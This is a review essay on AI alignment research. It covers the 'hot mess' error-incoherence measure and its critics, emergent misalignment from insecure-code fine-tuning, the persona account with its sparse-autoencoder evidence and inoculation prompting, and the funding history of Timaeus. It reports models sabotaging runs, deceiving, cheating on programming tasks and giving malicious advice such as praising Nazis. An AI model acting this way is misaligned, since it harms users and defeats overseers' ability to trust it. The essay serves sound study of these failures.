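| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a new attempt would pass the same test that a randomly chosen attempt failed. A model that improves from never passing a test to passing it nine times in ten makes far fewer errors, but its error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.9.

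Hägele and colleagues applied this measure to SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, using the tests that come with each problem. They used a probability-based version of the same division for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, from a harder science test called GPQA, and from a set of questions about safety-related behaviour, such as how a model would respond to being shut down. They mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. They did the research in the summer of 2025, so neither this paper nor *Utility Engineering* covers the models of 2026.

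### Length, size and difficulty

The clearest pattern Hägele and colleagues found was that error-incoherence was higher on questions a model reasoned about for longer. This held in every setting where they measured it. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took. Longer attempts also had more errors, which would lower error-incoherence for a single test, so the arithmetic in the table doesn't explain the rise.

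Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might still explain the correlation between reasoning length and error-incoherence. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the group with longer reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one can, in which case the correlation would be a property of the questions rather than the models. The critique accepts the correlation but denies that it supports a conclusion about how models fail.

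On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard questions. For Qwen3 on GPQA, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

The measure itself may account for some of the rise on hard questions, because a larger model may sometimes answer correctly where a smaller one always gave the same wrong answer. On easy questions, a large model may make its few remaining errors consistently. Some of these apparent errors could come from mistakes in the answer key, which the researchers assume has none.

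They also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. But these networks had no randomness in their output, so variance here meant that they finished in different places from different starting points, which is a different kind of inconsistency from giving different answers to the same question.

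Allowing more reasoning through the developer's settings slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging over several attempts reduced it much more, because variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical when an AI acts in the world, since it can't undo an action and try again.

The robust result therefore concerns a variable that the 2023 hypothesis did not mention. Sohl-Dickstein had predicted that coherence would fall as intelligence rose, but model size, the paper's main proxy for intelligence, had an inconsistent effect. Hägele and colleagues connect the result to the hypothesis by arguing that more capable models will take on longer and harder tasks. That is plausible, but tasks that are hard for today's models may be easy for their successors, and on easy tasks the larger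 models' errors were more consistent.

### Critics and revisions

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) objected mainly to the paper's definition of incoherence. Under that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever failed, and RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A co-author of the paper accepted the broken-model example but thought the nearly perfect model would still be in a better position, because the goals it pursued by mistake would vary from run to run.

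RobertM also complained that the paper "basically assumes away" deceptive systems that hide their goals. The author replied that such a system fits the framework easily, because it would consistently cause a particular unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. The table shows why it might not. A system that deliberately sabotaged a random one in ten of its runs, always for the same purpose, would have an error-incoherence of 0.9.

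Another of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* for the 2026 ICLR conference used "incoherence", which the revised paper replaced with "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". Even the narrower term may be too broad. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

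### One answer, two readings

Hägele and colleagues illustrate incoherence with a question about being disconnected, to which Sonnet 4's answer switched between A and B on almost every sample. They chose this question because it had some of the highest variance in the dataset. Under Mazeika and colleagues' method, the same answers would give a probability of about 50%, which counts as indifference, and a utility function can represent indifference by giving the two options equal values.

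Mazeika and colleagues averaged out the variation in models' answers to short questions to look for a stable ranking of outcomes, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error came from such variation. Both could be right about the same model, which might rank outcomes consistently and still fail unpredictably during a long programming task. The two studies are most similar on short, easy questions, where both found that larger models were more consistent.

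This could happen even if both groups chose their measures honestly. Someone who thinks of goals as rankings would naturally test for coherence with forced choices, while someone who thinks of incoherence as unpredictability would naturally use repeated runs. But a theorist who can decide what "coherent" means after hearing the other side's results can keep either theory. Neither test examined whether the unwanted actions of more capable systems increasingly serve the same goal, which is the claim that matters most for safety.

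### An experiment on which they would disagree

Researchers could test that claim by studying the direction of failures in long tasks. They would take several models of increasing capability from one family and fit utilities to each model's choices, this time allowing "no preference" as an answer. Each model would then work on long tasks in which it could depart from its instructions in two equally easy ways, one leading to an outcome with a higher fitted utility than the other. Over many runs, the researchers would count how often the departures led to the higher-utility outcome.

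If the departures had no consistent aim, about half would go each way. On the coherence account, the share going towards the preferred outcome should rise with capability and stay high as tasks get longer. On the hot mess account, the share should stay near half or fall towards half. Only the direction of a model's failures matters in this experiment, not their frequency, so a model that sabotaged one run in ten for a consistent purpose would count as coherent.

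The researchers would have to match the tasks for difficulty relative to each model, so that they didn't mistake the effects of difficulty for incoherence. They would also have to leave out outcomes that training had directly rewarded, because Hägele and colleagues already expect models to pursue badly chosen training goals consistently. If the departures showed no pattern, a defender of the coherence account could say that the forced choices didn't measure the goals that guide the model's actions. To guard against this, the researchers could fit a second utility function to the departures in half of the tasks and use it to predict the direction of the departures in the other half.

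## Emergent misalignment and the persona account that followed it

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that a language model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and recommend overdoses of sleeping pills. A leading explanation is that the training changed which character the model was playing. Unlike the theories about coherence, which came before the experiments that tested them, this explanation came after the result, so its later predictions are a better test of it than the result itself.

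### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Owain Evans, the paper's last author, told Filan on AXRP that the group found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. For one test they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it a little extra training on examples of insecure code. When they asked the model to rate its own alignment, it gave itself low scores. Betley wondered whether the scores were accurate and asked the model some open-ended questions.

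The training set had 6,000 examples. In each one, a user who seemed to be a novice asked for code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and no warning. The researchers then asked about other subjects, such as which historical figures the model would invite to dinner. The original GPT-4o gave practically no misaligned answers in thousands of samples. The fine-tuned model gave them about 6% of the time on questions the researchers had registered in advance. This is a fairer figure than the 20% on a smaller set of questions, which they had selected because the behaviour showed up there.

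Evans told Filan about most of the comparisons in the table, and he described the one with requested code in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

| Training data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that nobody requested | 6%, or 20% on selected questions |
| Secure code for almost the same requests | 1–2% at most |
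| Insecure code that the user requested, for example for a security class | Mostly disappeared |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Very few |
| Insecure code after a trigger, secure code otherwise | Only when the trigger was present |
| Number sequences with bad associations, such as 666 | Only when the question resembled the training data |

The comparison with requested code is the most informative. The assistant wrote insecure code in both cases, so insecure code alone can't explain the different results. The cases differed in whether the assistant seemed to be deceiving someone.

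Other groups reproduced the effect. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London got higher rates by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the effect in models trained on incorrect advice in eight fields, including law and car maintenance. It also reports the effect after reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer. Models told to behave badly had written much of the earlier training data, and some of their misalignment might have passed to the new model through the text. Reinforcement learning makes this less likely because a score carries far less information than text.

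The measured rates of emergent misalignment are less certain than its existence. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the usual method classified a small Qwen model as misaligned even after it was trained on benign datasets. Some answers only carried a trained habit into unrelated questions, such as giving risky financial advice in reply to "What is your wish?" The post proposes reserving the term for a general change of personality, such as hostility to humans on every subject.

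### What researchers expected

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues ran a small survey of AI researchers, including safety researchers, to see whether they could predict the result. Unlike the respondents to Turner's maze questionnaire, these researchers weren't told that there was a finding to predict. Evans told both interviewers that respondents had not expected it. He described their answers only in general terms, so the survey can't be used to calculate a Bayes factor. But it shows that the result seemed unlikely before people had an explanation for it.

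Evans also told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalization. The main candidate for one is *Simulators*, a 2022 essay published under the name janus, which described a language model as a simulator of many characters rather than as a single agent. People have since read emergent misalignment as a natural consequence of this idea, but nobody seems to have published the prediction before the experiment. Some of the safety researchers in the survey probably knew the essay, but they didn't draw that conclusion from it either.

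### A choice of characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written by three Anthropic researchers a year after the emergent misalignment finding, gives the fullest statement of the persona account. It credits the idea to earlier writers, including janus. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by and about an enormous variety of people, fictional characters and machines. To predict it well, the model has to represent their personalities and aims. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to.

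Marks and colleagues derive a rule from this for predicting what training will do. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that response in that situation, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character. For example, someone who secretly adds security holes to a novice's code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways. Evans had given the same explanation informally on AXRP.

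The strictest version of the persona account treats training as Bayesian updating about who the Assistant is. Suppose the candidates are an honest programmer, who gives unsuspecting users insecure code 1% of the time, and two other characters, who each do so half the time.

| Character | Before training | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest in everything | 98% | 49% | 2% |
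| Malicious in everything | 1.5% | 38% | 74% |
| Malicious only when writing code | 0.5% | 13% | 25% |

The two malicious characters are equally likely to write the code, so the broad villain remains three times as probable as the other, as it was after pretraining. If the user had requested insecure code, the honest programmer would have been as likely as the others to supply it, so the probabilities would not have changed.

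This explains the direction of the result but not its size. After 6,000 examples, the strict version would leave almost no probability on the honest character, yet GPT-4o still gave mostly normal answers. Evans suggests that the ordinary persona still applies to questions that look nothing like the training data, that the pressure to change stops once the model reliably writes insecure code, and that a malicious character can answer an innocent question innocently. These suggestions are sensible, but he made them after seeing the percentages. Someone could also fit almost any percentage by changing the ratio between the two kinds of villain. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong.

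The choice of character is flexible too. A careless or incompetent programmer would also write insecure code, so the persona account could have explained an assistant that became sloppy about everything just as easily. The original result helped to settle which character the account should have predicted, so it gives the account little support by itself. The comparison with requested code is better evidence, because the account implies the direction of the difference whatever the exact probabilities are.

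### Searching for the persona

If training selects a character that the model already had, researchers should be able to find traces of that character inside the network. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, a large share of which people can interpret. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining, which gave them 2.1 million features, and compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most on 44 test questions, added each one to the original model's activations, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

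The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Six of the other nine features related to sarcasm or mockery, and the remaining three to fiction or first-person narrative. None was specifically about code or medicine, which is some evidence for the persona account. Some of the reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad answers also wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

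The method favoured this outcome in two ways. First, Wang and colleagues chose the features for how strongly they affected misalignment, so that effect was expected. The new finding was what the features seemed to represent, which the researchers judged after finding them. Second, a tool trained on pretraining text is poorly suited to finding a feature that fine-tuning creates from scratch. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that researchers may find features left over from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones.

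The toxic persona feature did better in a later test, since it had been chosen before the test was run. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature became noticeably more active at only 5% bad examples, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored zero on the main test, but it had become more deceptive.

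Some results fit the idea of a single villainous persona less well. Models trained on bad advice recommended more crimes and gave more false answers, whereas adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more crimes but not give more false answers. No single feature reproduced the pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they have a limited understanding of how the features combine. A mixture of characters could explain these results, but the persona account rules out fewer outcomes if researchers can combine more characters.

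Two papers from 2026 repeated the search under different conditions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) examined four open-weight models. Fine-tuning again strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously aligned models. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories of villains and domination. This shows what the features respond to, but it doesn't show that a model trained without those stories would have stayed aligned.

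*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) more directly addresses the problem of describing the cause after the fact. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the network's activations before any misaligned model existed, so they could not choose directions to match one. They then tested whether those directions could produce the behaviour, using random sets of equal size as a control. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a prediction of the persona account that could have failed.

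### Requesting the bad behaviour

The comparison with requested code led to a training method called inoculation prompting. Developers who can't remove bad examples from their data add an instruction that requests the bad behaviour, then remove it when people use the model. On the persona account, a response that follows an instruction is only weak evidence of the Assistant's character. Tan and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. When tested without that instruction, the trained models showed no broad misalignment.

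This success for the account was not very surprising, because the 2025 experiment had already shown that a request removes most of the effect. Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve characters. They observe that training has less to change when an instruction already produces the behaviour. If this explains the effect, the instructions that most strongly produce a trait before training should best prevent the model from acquiring it.

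They tested this with harmless traits by training a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the instruction requested brevity, the model learned almost as much playfulness as usual but almost no brevity. Measurements taken before training predicted much of what happened afterwards. In one case, the instruction produced more of a trait than the training examples contained, and they expected the model to end up with less of the trait than it started with. The persona account explains why a request should help, but this rival account also predicts how much a particular request will help.

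Tan and colleagues also found that some prompts could bring the misalignment back after inoculation. Telling an inoculated model "You are evil" did so easily, while "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" each brought back some of it. The effect of "You write secure code" is hard to explain with the persona account, because nobody would infer malice from a request for secure code. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to associate mentions of writing code with the misaligned behaviour.

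*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same pattern on three datasets. Inoculation stopped the general misalignment but left some that appeared only in particular contexts. Diluting the bad data with good data had a similar effect. After training on a mixture that included malicious fish recipes, a model misbehaved when the conversation turned to the sea. A supporter of the persona account can say that the model learned to play one character in conversations about the sea and another elsewhere. The original experiment with a trigger had already shown that this was possible. But the account doesn't yet explain when training will change the Assistant in general and when it will create a second character that appears only in some contexts.

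### Stories about AI

The persona account holds that the Assistant draws on the AI systems described in a model's pretraining text, so it also predicts that a model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI systems should behave better. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, and adding documents about aligned AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

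People had worried about this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy before the experiment, so the result had been predicted. But the prediction was easy, because anyone who thinks language models imitate what they read would expect stories about bad AI to make a model behave badly, whether or not it represents distinct characters. The effect also survived post-training, which is more informative because a developer might have expected thousands of examples of good behaviour to override some earlier stories.

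Tice and colleagues also didn't test the persona account's explanation of emergent misalignment. Researchers could test this by pretraining several models on text with different proportions of characters who are malicious in general and characters who are malicious in only one area, then fine-tuning each model on insecure code. If the persona account is right, models pretrained mostly on the second kind of character should become less broadly misaligned than the others. This experiment would also help distinguish the persona account from its closest rival.

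### Rival explanations

The rival explanation is that training reaches broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who studied how stable the two solutions are and used an added penalty to search for fine-tuning that avoids broad misalignment. Evans regards ease and persona as parts of one explanation, because a generally bad assistant is a more familiar personality than one that behaves badly only when writing Python. They would be separate explanations if the broad solution were easier to reach for a reason unrelated to characters, such as the geometry of the network.

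In a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) further hypothesized that training rewards malice in the code examples while nothing in the data pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. Evans also reported that the effect appears in models never trained on human preferences. This rules out the idea that fine-tuning merely breaks earlier safety training, and it fits the persona account's emphasis on pretraining.

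Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to explain why a model becomes misaligned on some questions but not others. They report tentative evidence that the model's activations on a question before fine-tuning can predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. Fine-tuning also changed activations on the training prompts and the test questions in overlapping ways. This suggests that misalignment may spread between similar prompts. The persona account is compatible with that, but it doesn't predict which questions will be affected.

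*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) conflicts more directly with the persona account. On the persona account, the model keeps its full range of characters and enacts a different one, whereas in persona-model collapse, harmful training damages the model's ability to keep the characters distinct. Both fit the observation that a fine-tuned model may answer the same question kindly one time and cruelly the next. To distinguish them, the paper proposes training on harmful data with an added objective that preserves how the base model answers questionnaires as various characters. If the Assistant still turned villainous while the other characters stayed intact, this would show that its character can change without a collapse.

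Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, which removed nearly all the misalignment. Correct health advice worked almost as well. A brief second round of training might undo a brief first round for many reasons, so this easy repair is weak support for the idea that a model has a single internal scale from good to evil, although some people cite it as such. The model repaired with health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice seems to have suppressed the wider misbehaviour without removing the tendency to write insecure code.

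### Badly played characters

The persona account can explain differing results from models trained to obey harmful requests. In the 2025 experiment, such a model helped with dangerous projects but rarely gave malicious answers of its own. Evans later told 80,000 Hours that some of Anthropic's internal models, trained to help with anything, were somewhat malicious. The account can attribute the first result to an obliging character and the second to a callous one, but nobody had published a rule for deciding which character to expect.

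Marks and colleagues discuss several kinds of behaviour that don't seem to come from any character. Models capable of advanced mathematics have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make some models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues compare the arithmetic mistake to that of a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and gives a character the wrong figure. The comparison is fair for simple errors, but if it covers everything strange a model does, no behaviour can count against the persona account.

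In their most interesting case, they wrote a message in the user's voice that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and asked for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. They then had the model complete the user's sentence about how the coin had landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same network before post-training split almost evenly between the two outcomes.

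The Assistant wasn't speaking, so its preferences should not have affected the coin. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations: the network has acquired preferences of its own, it has learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like, or other characters have picked up the Assistant's traits. Only the first requires an agent behind the character, and in that case a developer could understand the Assistant perfectly and still mispredict the system's behavior.

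## How grantmakers have used confirmed predictions

Few grantmakers explain their funding decisions in public. The funding of Timaeus, the group behind developmental interpretability, is unusually well documented because the group raised its first money on Manifund, where applications and donors' comments are public. Confirmed predictions are prominent in Timaeus's account of its own progress and in one later review, but the people who awarded the money mostly gave other reasons for doing so.

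### A six-month test

In summer 2023 Hoogland, Murfet and others applied for funding on Manifund to spend six months assessing developmental interpretability. They expected to gather enough evidence in that time to "confirm" that the programme was viable. They planned to finish analysing phase transitions in the toy model of superposition, do the same for induction heads, and then look for transitions in various networks with known circuits. They would also compare the structures that formed at each transition with those in the finished network.

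The first two tests were unlikely to end the programme, because the team had already presented preliminary work on the toy model and induction heads were also familiar. The team didn't specify how many networks could lack transitions before it would abandon the programme. The longer research plan behind the proposal listed ways the programme could fail, but without numbers.

Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", who award grants at their own discretion. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, reports that four of them gave the project a total of $143,200. Evan Hubinger gave the most, and the others were Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd. The total was $112,000 when Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* came out that summer.

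Larger grants followed. The last column of the table shows which of the group's main results were public by then.

| When | Funder | Amount | Results by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 | Preliminary work on the toy model |
| Autumn 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,000 or $500,000 | The toy-model paper, at about the same time |
| 2024 | Manifund donors | $80,680 | First transformer results |
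| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | Estimates of λ for single attention heads |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to the merged organization Resolution | $160 million | Estimates for models with billions of parameters |

Richardson gives the higher figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant, and Manifund (2026) gives the lower one. Manifund also lists two grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, so the $1.5 million grant is probably the January award.

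### What the first donors relied on

The regrantors gave the first money before the tests, so they had to judge the plan and the people. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, gave $20,000. He had read several posts and watched several talks about the work, but still felt he didn't "entirely grasp the research direction". He could have studied it longer, but thought he already knew enough for a grant of that size.

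Hoogland had impressed Kidd as a MATS scholar, and Murfet had impressed him at a conference. Kidd also cited Hubinger's endorsement, the shortage of AI safety organizations in Australia, and the chance to employ physicists and mathematicians. The team had told him it needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. He hoped the grant would help the team find out early whether SLT was useful for safety.

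Hubinger had been Hoogland's mentor at MATS. Richardson considers this the ideal situation for regranting, because a donor who trusts Hubinger can benefit from what he knows privately about an applicant. Manifund later wrote that Weinberg and Kidd added money because of Hubinger's funding and endorsement. According to the 2023 newsletter, however, Weinberg was already excited about the project and offered to match 10% of other regrants, and Hubinger accepted.

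The order matters to anyone who treats the four donors' support as evidence for the theory. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if all four had examined SLT separately and liked it than if some of them were following a colleague who had mentored the applicant.

The donors' comments probably influenced larger funders too. Manifund (2025) believes that early public comments from Hubinger and Kidd helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Hoogland told Richardson he was fairly sure Manifund's support played a significant role. A comment by someone who said he didn't fully understand the research may therefore have helped persuade a funder to give several times as much.

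### "Confirmed" and "validated"

In 2024 Timaeus asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 to apply its methods to practical safety problems. It had raised about $800,000 since October 2023. It reported that it had "confirmed that phase transitions are real", but limited this claim to simple models such as the toy model.

In a comment supporting the application, Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR.AI, praised the team's execution and gave the team some credit for persuading other researchers to study how networks change during training. But he hadn't evaluated the research in depth and didn't understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach was tractable. He wanted a "higher burden of evidence" for this kind of theory because he had seen several elegant approximations that explained very little.

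His example was the neural tangent kernel. This approximation treats a very wide network as if its weights barely move during training, which lets mathematicians work out exactly what the network will learn. The theorems are correct, but the weights of practical networks move much more. The neural tangent kernel's weak point is therefore its bridging assumption, as it is for SLT.

Gleave disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's co-working space. Austin Chen of Manifund thanked Gleave for the disclosure and approved the grant. Timaeus eventually received $80,680, about 12% of what it asked for.

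Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) explains the much larger award of January 2025 in one sentence, saying that Timaeus was using SLT to understand how training data and architecture determine the way models generalize, and that this could lead to valuable applications in alignment. The explanation doesn't mention phase transitions or any successful prediction.

Richardson's review, published a few months later, relied on the predictions much more. He wrote that the programme's key insight about the "existence and significance of phase transitions has been validated", and that the agenda had proved worth pursuing. He also called the post a set of low-confidence opinions and said he wasn't well placed to judge how likely the programme was to succeed.

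His claim was stronger than the applicants' own. A review that invited donors to fund the next round of regranting omitted Timaeus's qualification about larger models.

Richardson also went from claiming that phase transitions are real and important to claiming that studying them is worthwhile for alignment. This is the mistake described earlier, of treating support for one part of a theory as support for the rest. However, an agenda can be worth pursuing even if it will probably fail, and Richardson said he liked this one partly because it would matter a great deal if it were true. Whether he was right depends on how much the results changed the agenda's odds of success.

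### From 3% to 7%

Suppose a grantmaker is certain that SLT's theorems are true, but gives a 30% chance to the bridging assumption that gradient descent is similar enough to Bayesian learning for the theorems to describe real networks. If that assumption holds, the grantmaker gives the theory a 10% chance of helping to make AI safer. The chance that it helps by this route is then 1 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. These figures are illustrative.

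Now an experiment supports the bridging assumption with a Bayes factor of 5. This raises the odds in its favour from 3:7 to 15:7, a probability of about 68%. The theorems were already certain and the 10% hasn't changed, so the chance that the theory helps rises to about 7%.

| Evidence | Bridging assumption | Usefulness if it holds | Chance that the theory helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 3% |
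| Bayes factor of 1.5 for the bridge | 39% | 10% | 4% |
| Bayes factor of 5 for the bridge | 68% | 10% | 7% |
| Bayes factor of 50 for the bridge | 96% | 10% | 10% |
| Bayes factor of 5 for usefulness only | 30% | 36% | 11% |

A 7% chance of making AI safer might be well worth $1.5 million, and the experiment has more than doubled that chance. But a grantmaker who hears that the theory has been "validated" may be thinking of the 68% chance that the bridge holds. Further experiments on the bridge cannot raise the chance of making AI safer above 10%. An equally strong result about usefulness would raise it to 11%, even if the bridge were still as doubtful as it was before the experiment.

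Gleave's higher burden of evidence can also be quantified. If he initially gave the bridging assumption only a 10% chance, because so many similar approximations had disappointed him, he would need a Bayes factor of about 19 to reach the same 68%. A factor of 5 would raise his estimate only to 36%.

The four projects in the 2024 application were meant to be useful. The most direct test of usefulness was a small evaluation that would check a model's internals for backdoors and deceptive behaviour that researchers had deliberately put there. Finding them where ordinary behavioural tests failed would have been the kind of evidence in the table's last row. According to the August 2026 close-out, the group didn't carry out two of the projects, and the other two turned into different research.

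This is weak evidence that SLT is useless for safety, since the donors had supplied so little of the budget. Timaeus had other funding, including grants from Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute, but its priorities had changed. Someone else built a backdoor detector with a closely related method, which is modest evidence for the theory.

### Betting on people and tools

The calculation leaves out the possibility that a good team gives up on its theory and does something else useful. Gleave expected Timaeus to recognize a dead end eventually and move to other valuable work. The experiment's result matters less to a grantmaker who has more trust in the team to do this. For example, if a grantmaker puts the chance of other useful work at 10%, whether or not SLT helps, the successful experiment raises the total chance of a benefit from about 13% to 16%.

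A successful experiment can also raise grantmakers' trust in a research team. The toy-model experiment required mathematics and careful programming, and a weak team would probably have failed at one of them. The experiments on transformers produced a working estimator of λ, which other researchers can use even if they doubt that training resembles Bayesian learning. But a skilled team can produce good experiments and tools from a false theory, so evidence of the team's skill isn't evidence for the theory.

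Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, made a similar distinction about Manifold, a prediction-market site that received $200,000. In the grant report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), he noted that the founders had built the site impressively fast. He took this speed mostly as evidence that the team was skilled and cohesive, and less as evidence that prediction markets were the best use of their time.

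The same report explains why the fund supported shard theory. Oliver Habryka had never found the theory very exciting, but he recommended $220,000 for a year of Turner's research, which included work on it. He thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach that Habryka often considered fruitless. Habryka thought it more important to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he could already foresee.

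This grant decision comes closest to treating a surprising result as evidence. Habryka was a sceptic, so loyalty to the theory can't explain his surprise. But he didn't say what he had expected in enough detail for anyone to check, and the recent work he singled out was on steering models with added vectors, not on the theory. He also regretted the formal presentation of Turner's earlier theorems about power-seeking AI, because readers kept overestimating what the theorems showed.

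Grantmakers rely even more on other people's opinions when they can't follow the work. Habryka also recommended $100,000 for Kosoy, whose research applies mathematical learning theory to alignment. He had engaged relatively little with its core and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on positive references and the understanding she showed in online discussions.

In 2024 Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme that helps academics from other fields move into AI safety. A few months after the post about the fractal, he listed Shai's work on computational mechanics among the programme's highlights. He added that he didn't really know how to evaluate such research and would rather defer to experts.

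Some funders support theory mainly to diversify the approaches they fund. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, offers up to £1 million per project, and occasionally more, through its Alignment Project. The institute names learning theory and information theory among the fields that alignment needs. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million to the project's fund of more than £27 million. OpenAI argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that outside conceptual work is especially important if today's main methods stop working as AI advances, and says it wants this work to be "uncorrelated" with the rest.

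On this argument, a theory with a 3% chance of helping could be worth more than a method with a 10% chance, if the theory would help in exactly the situations where everything else had failed. A funder who accepts this doesn't need a confirmed prediction before making the first grant. Predictions become more useful later, when the funder is supporting a dozen theories that are each unlikely to help and has to choose which to drop.

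### The $160 million grant

In 2026 Timaeus merged with researchers from UK AISI's alignment team to form Resolution, which plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant according to Manifund (2026). The public case for the award was not based on SLT's successful predictions.

That case comes from Resolution, the recipient, so it may not match what persuaded Coefficient Giving. Resolution argues that AI systems can now make real progress in theoretical research, and that superintelligence may be only a few years away. It wants enough people and computing power to keep up with the companies building superintelligence. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Of the total, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs.

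Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and SLT is one of them. The founders think SLT may show when to intervene in a model's training but can't determine what behaviour to aim for. This is a much more modest role than SLT had in the 2023 proposal.

Resolution plans to use predictions for quality control. AI systems that do research can generate many plausible but false results. The founders expect to catch more of these by using theory to make predictions and then testing them, because an error would have to go undetected in both the mathematics and the experiment.

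Manifund used the grant to value its own early support for Timaeus as if it had invested in a start-up. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised in 2023, which gives a return of 53 times. By this estimate, the first $143,000 was worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's entire regranting budget up to then ($5.2 million).

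Manifund makes clear that the 20% is a guess. At 5%, the return would be about 13 times and the stake would be worth $1.9 million. A deeper problem is that the calculation measures how much money later funders provided, not how much safer AI became. A start-up's investors can overpay too, but they eventually find out whether the company makes a profit. Nothing comparable corrects a charity's valuation. The early donors' endorsements also probably helped attract some of the later money here.

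### Safe tests and missing failures

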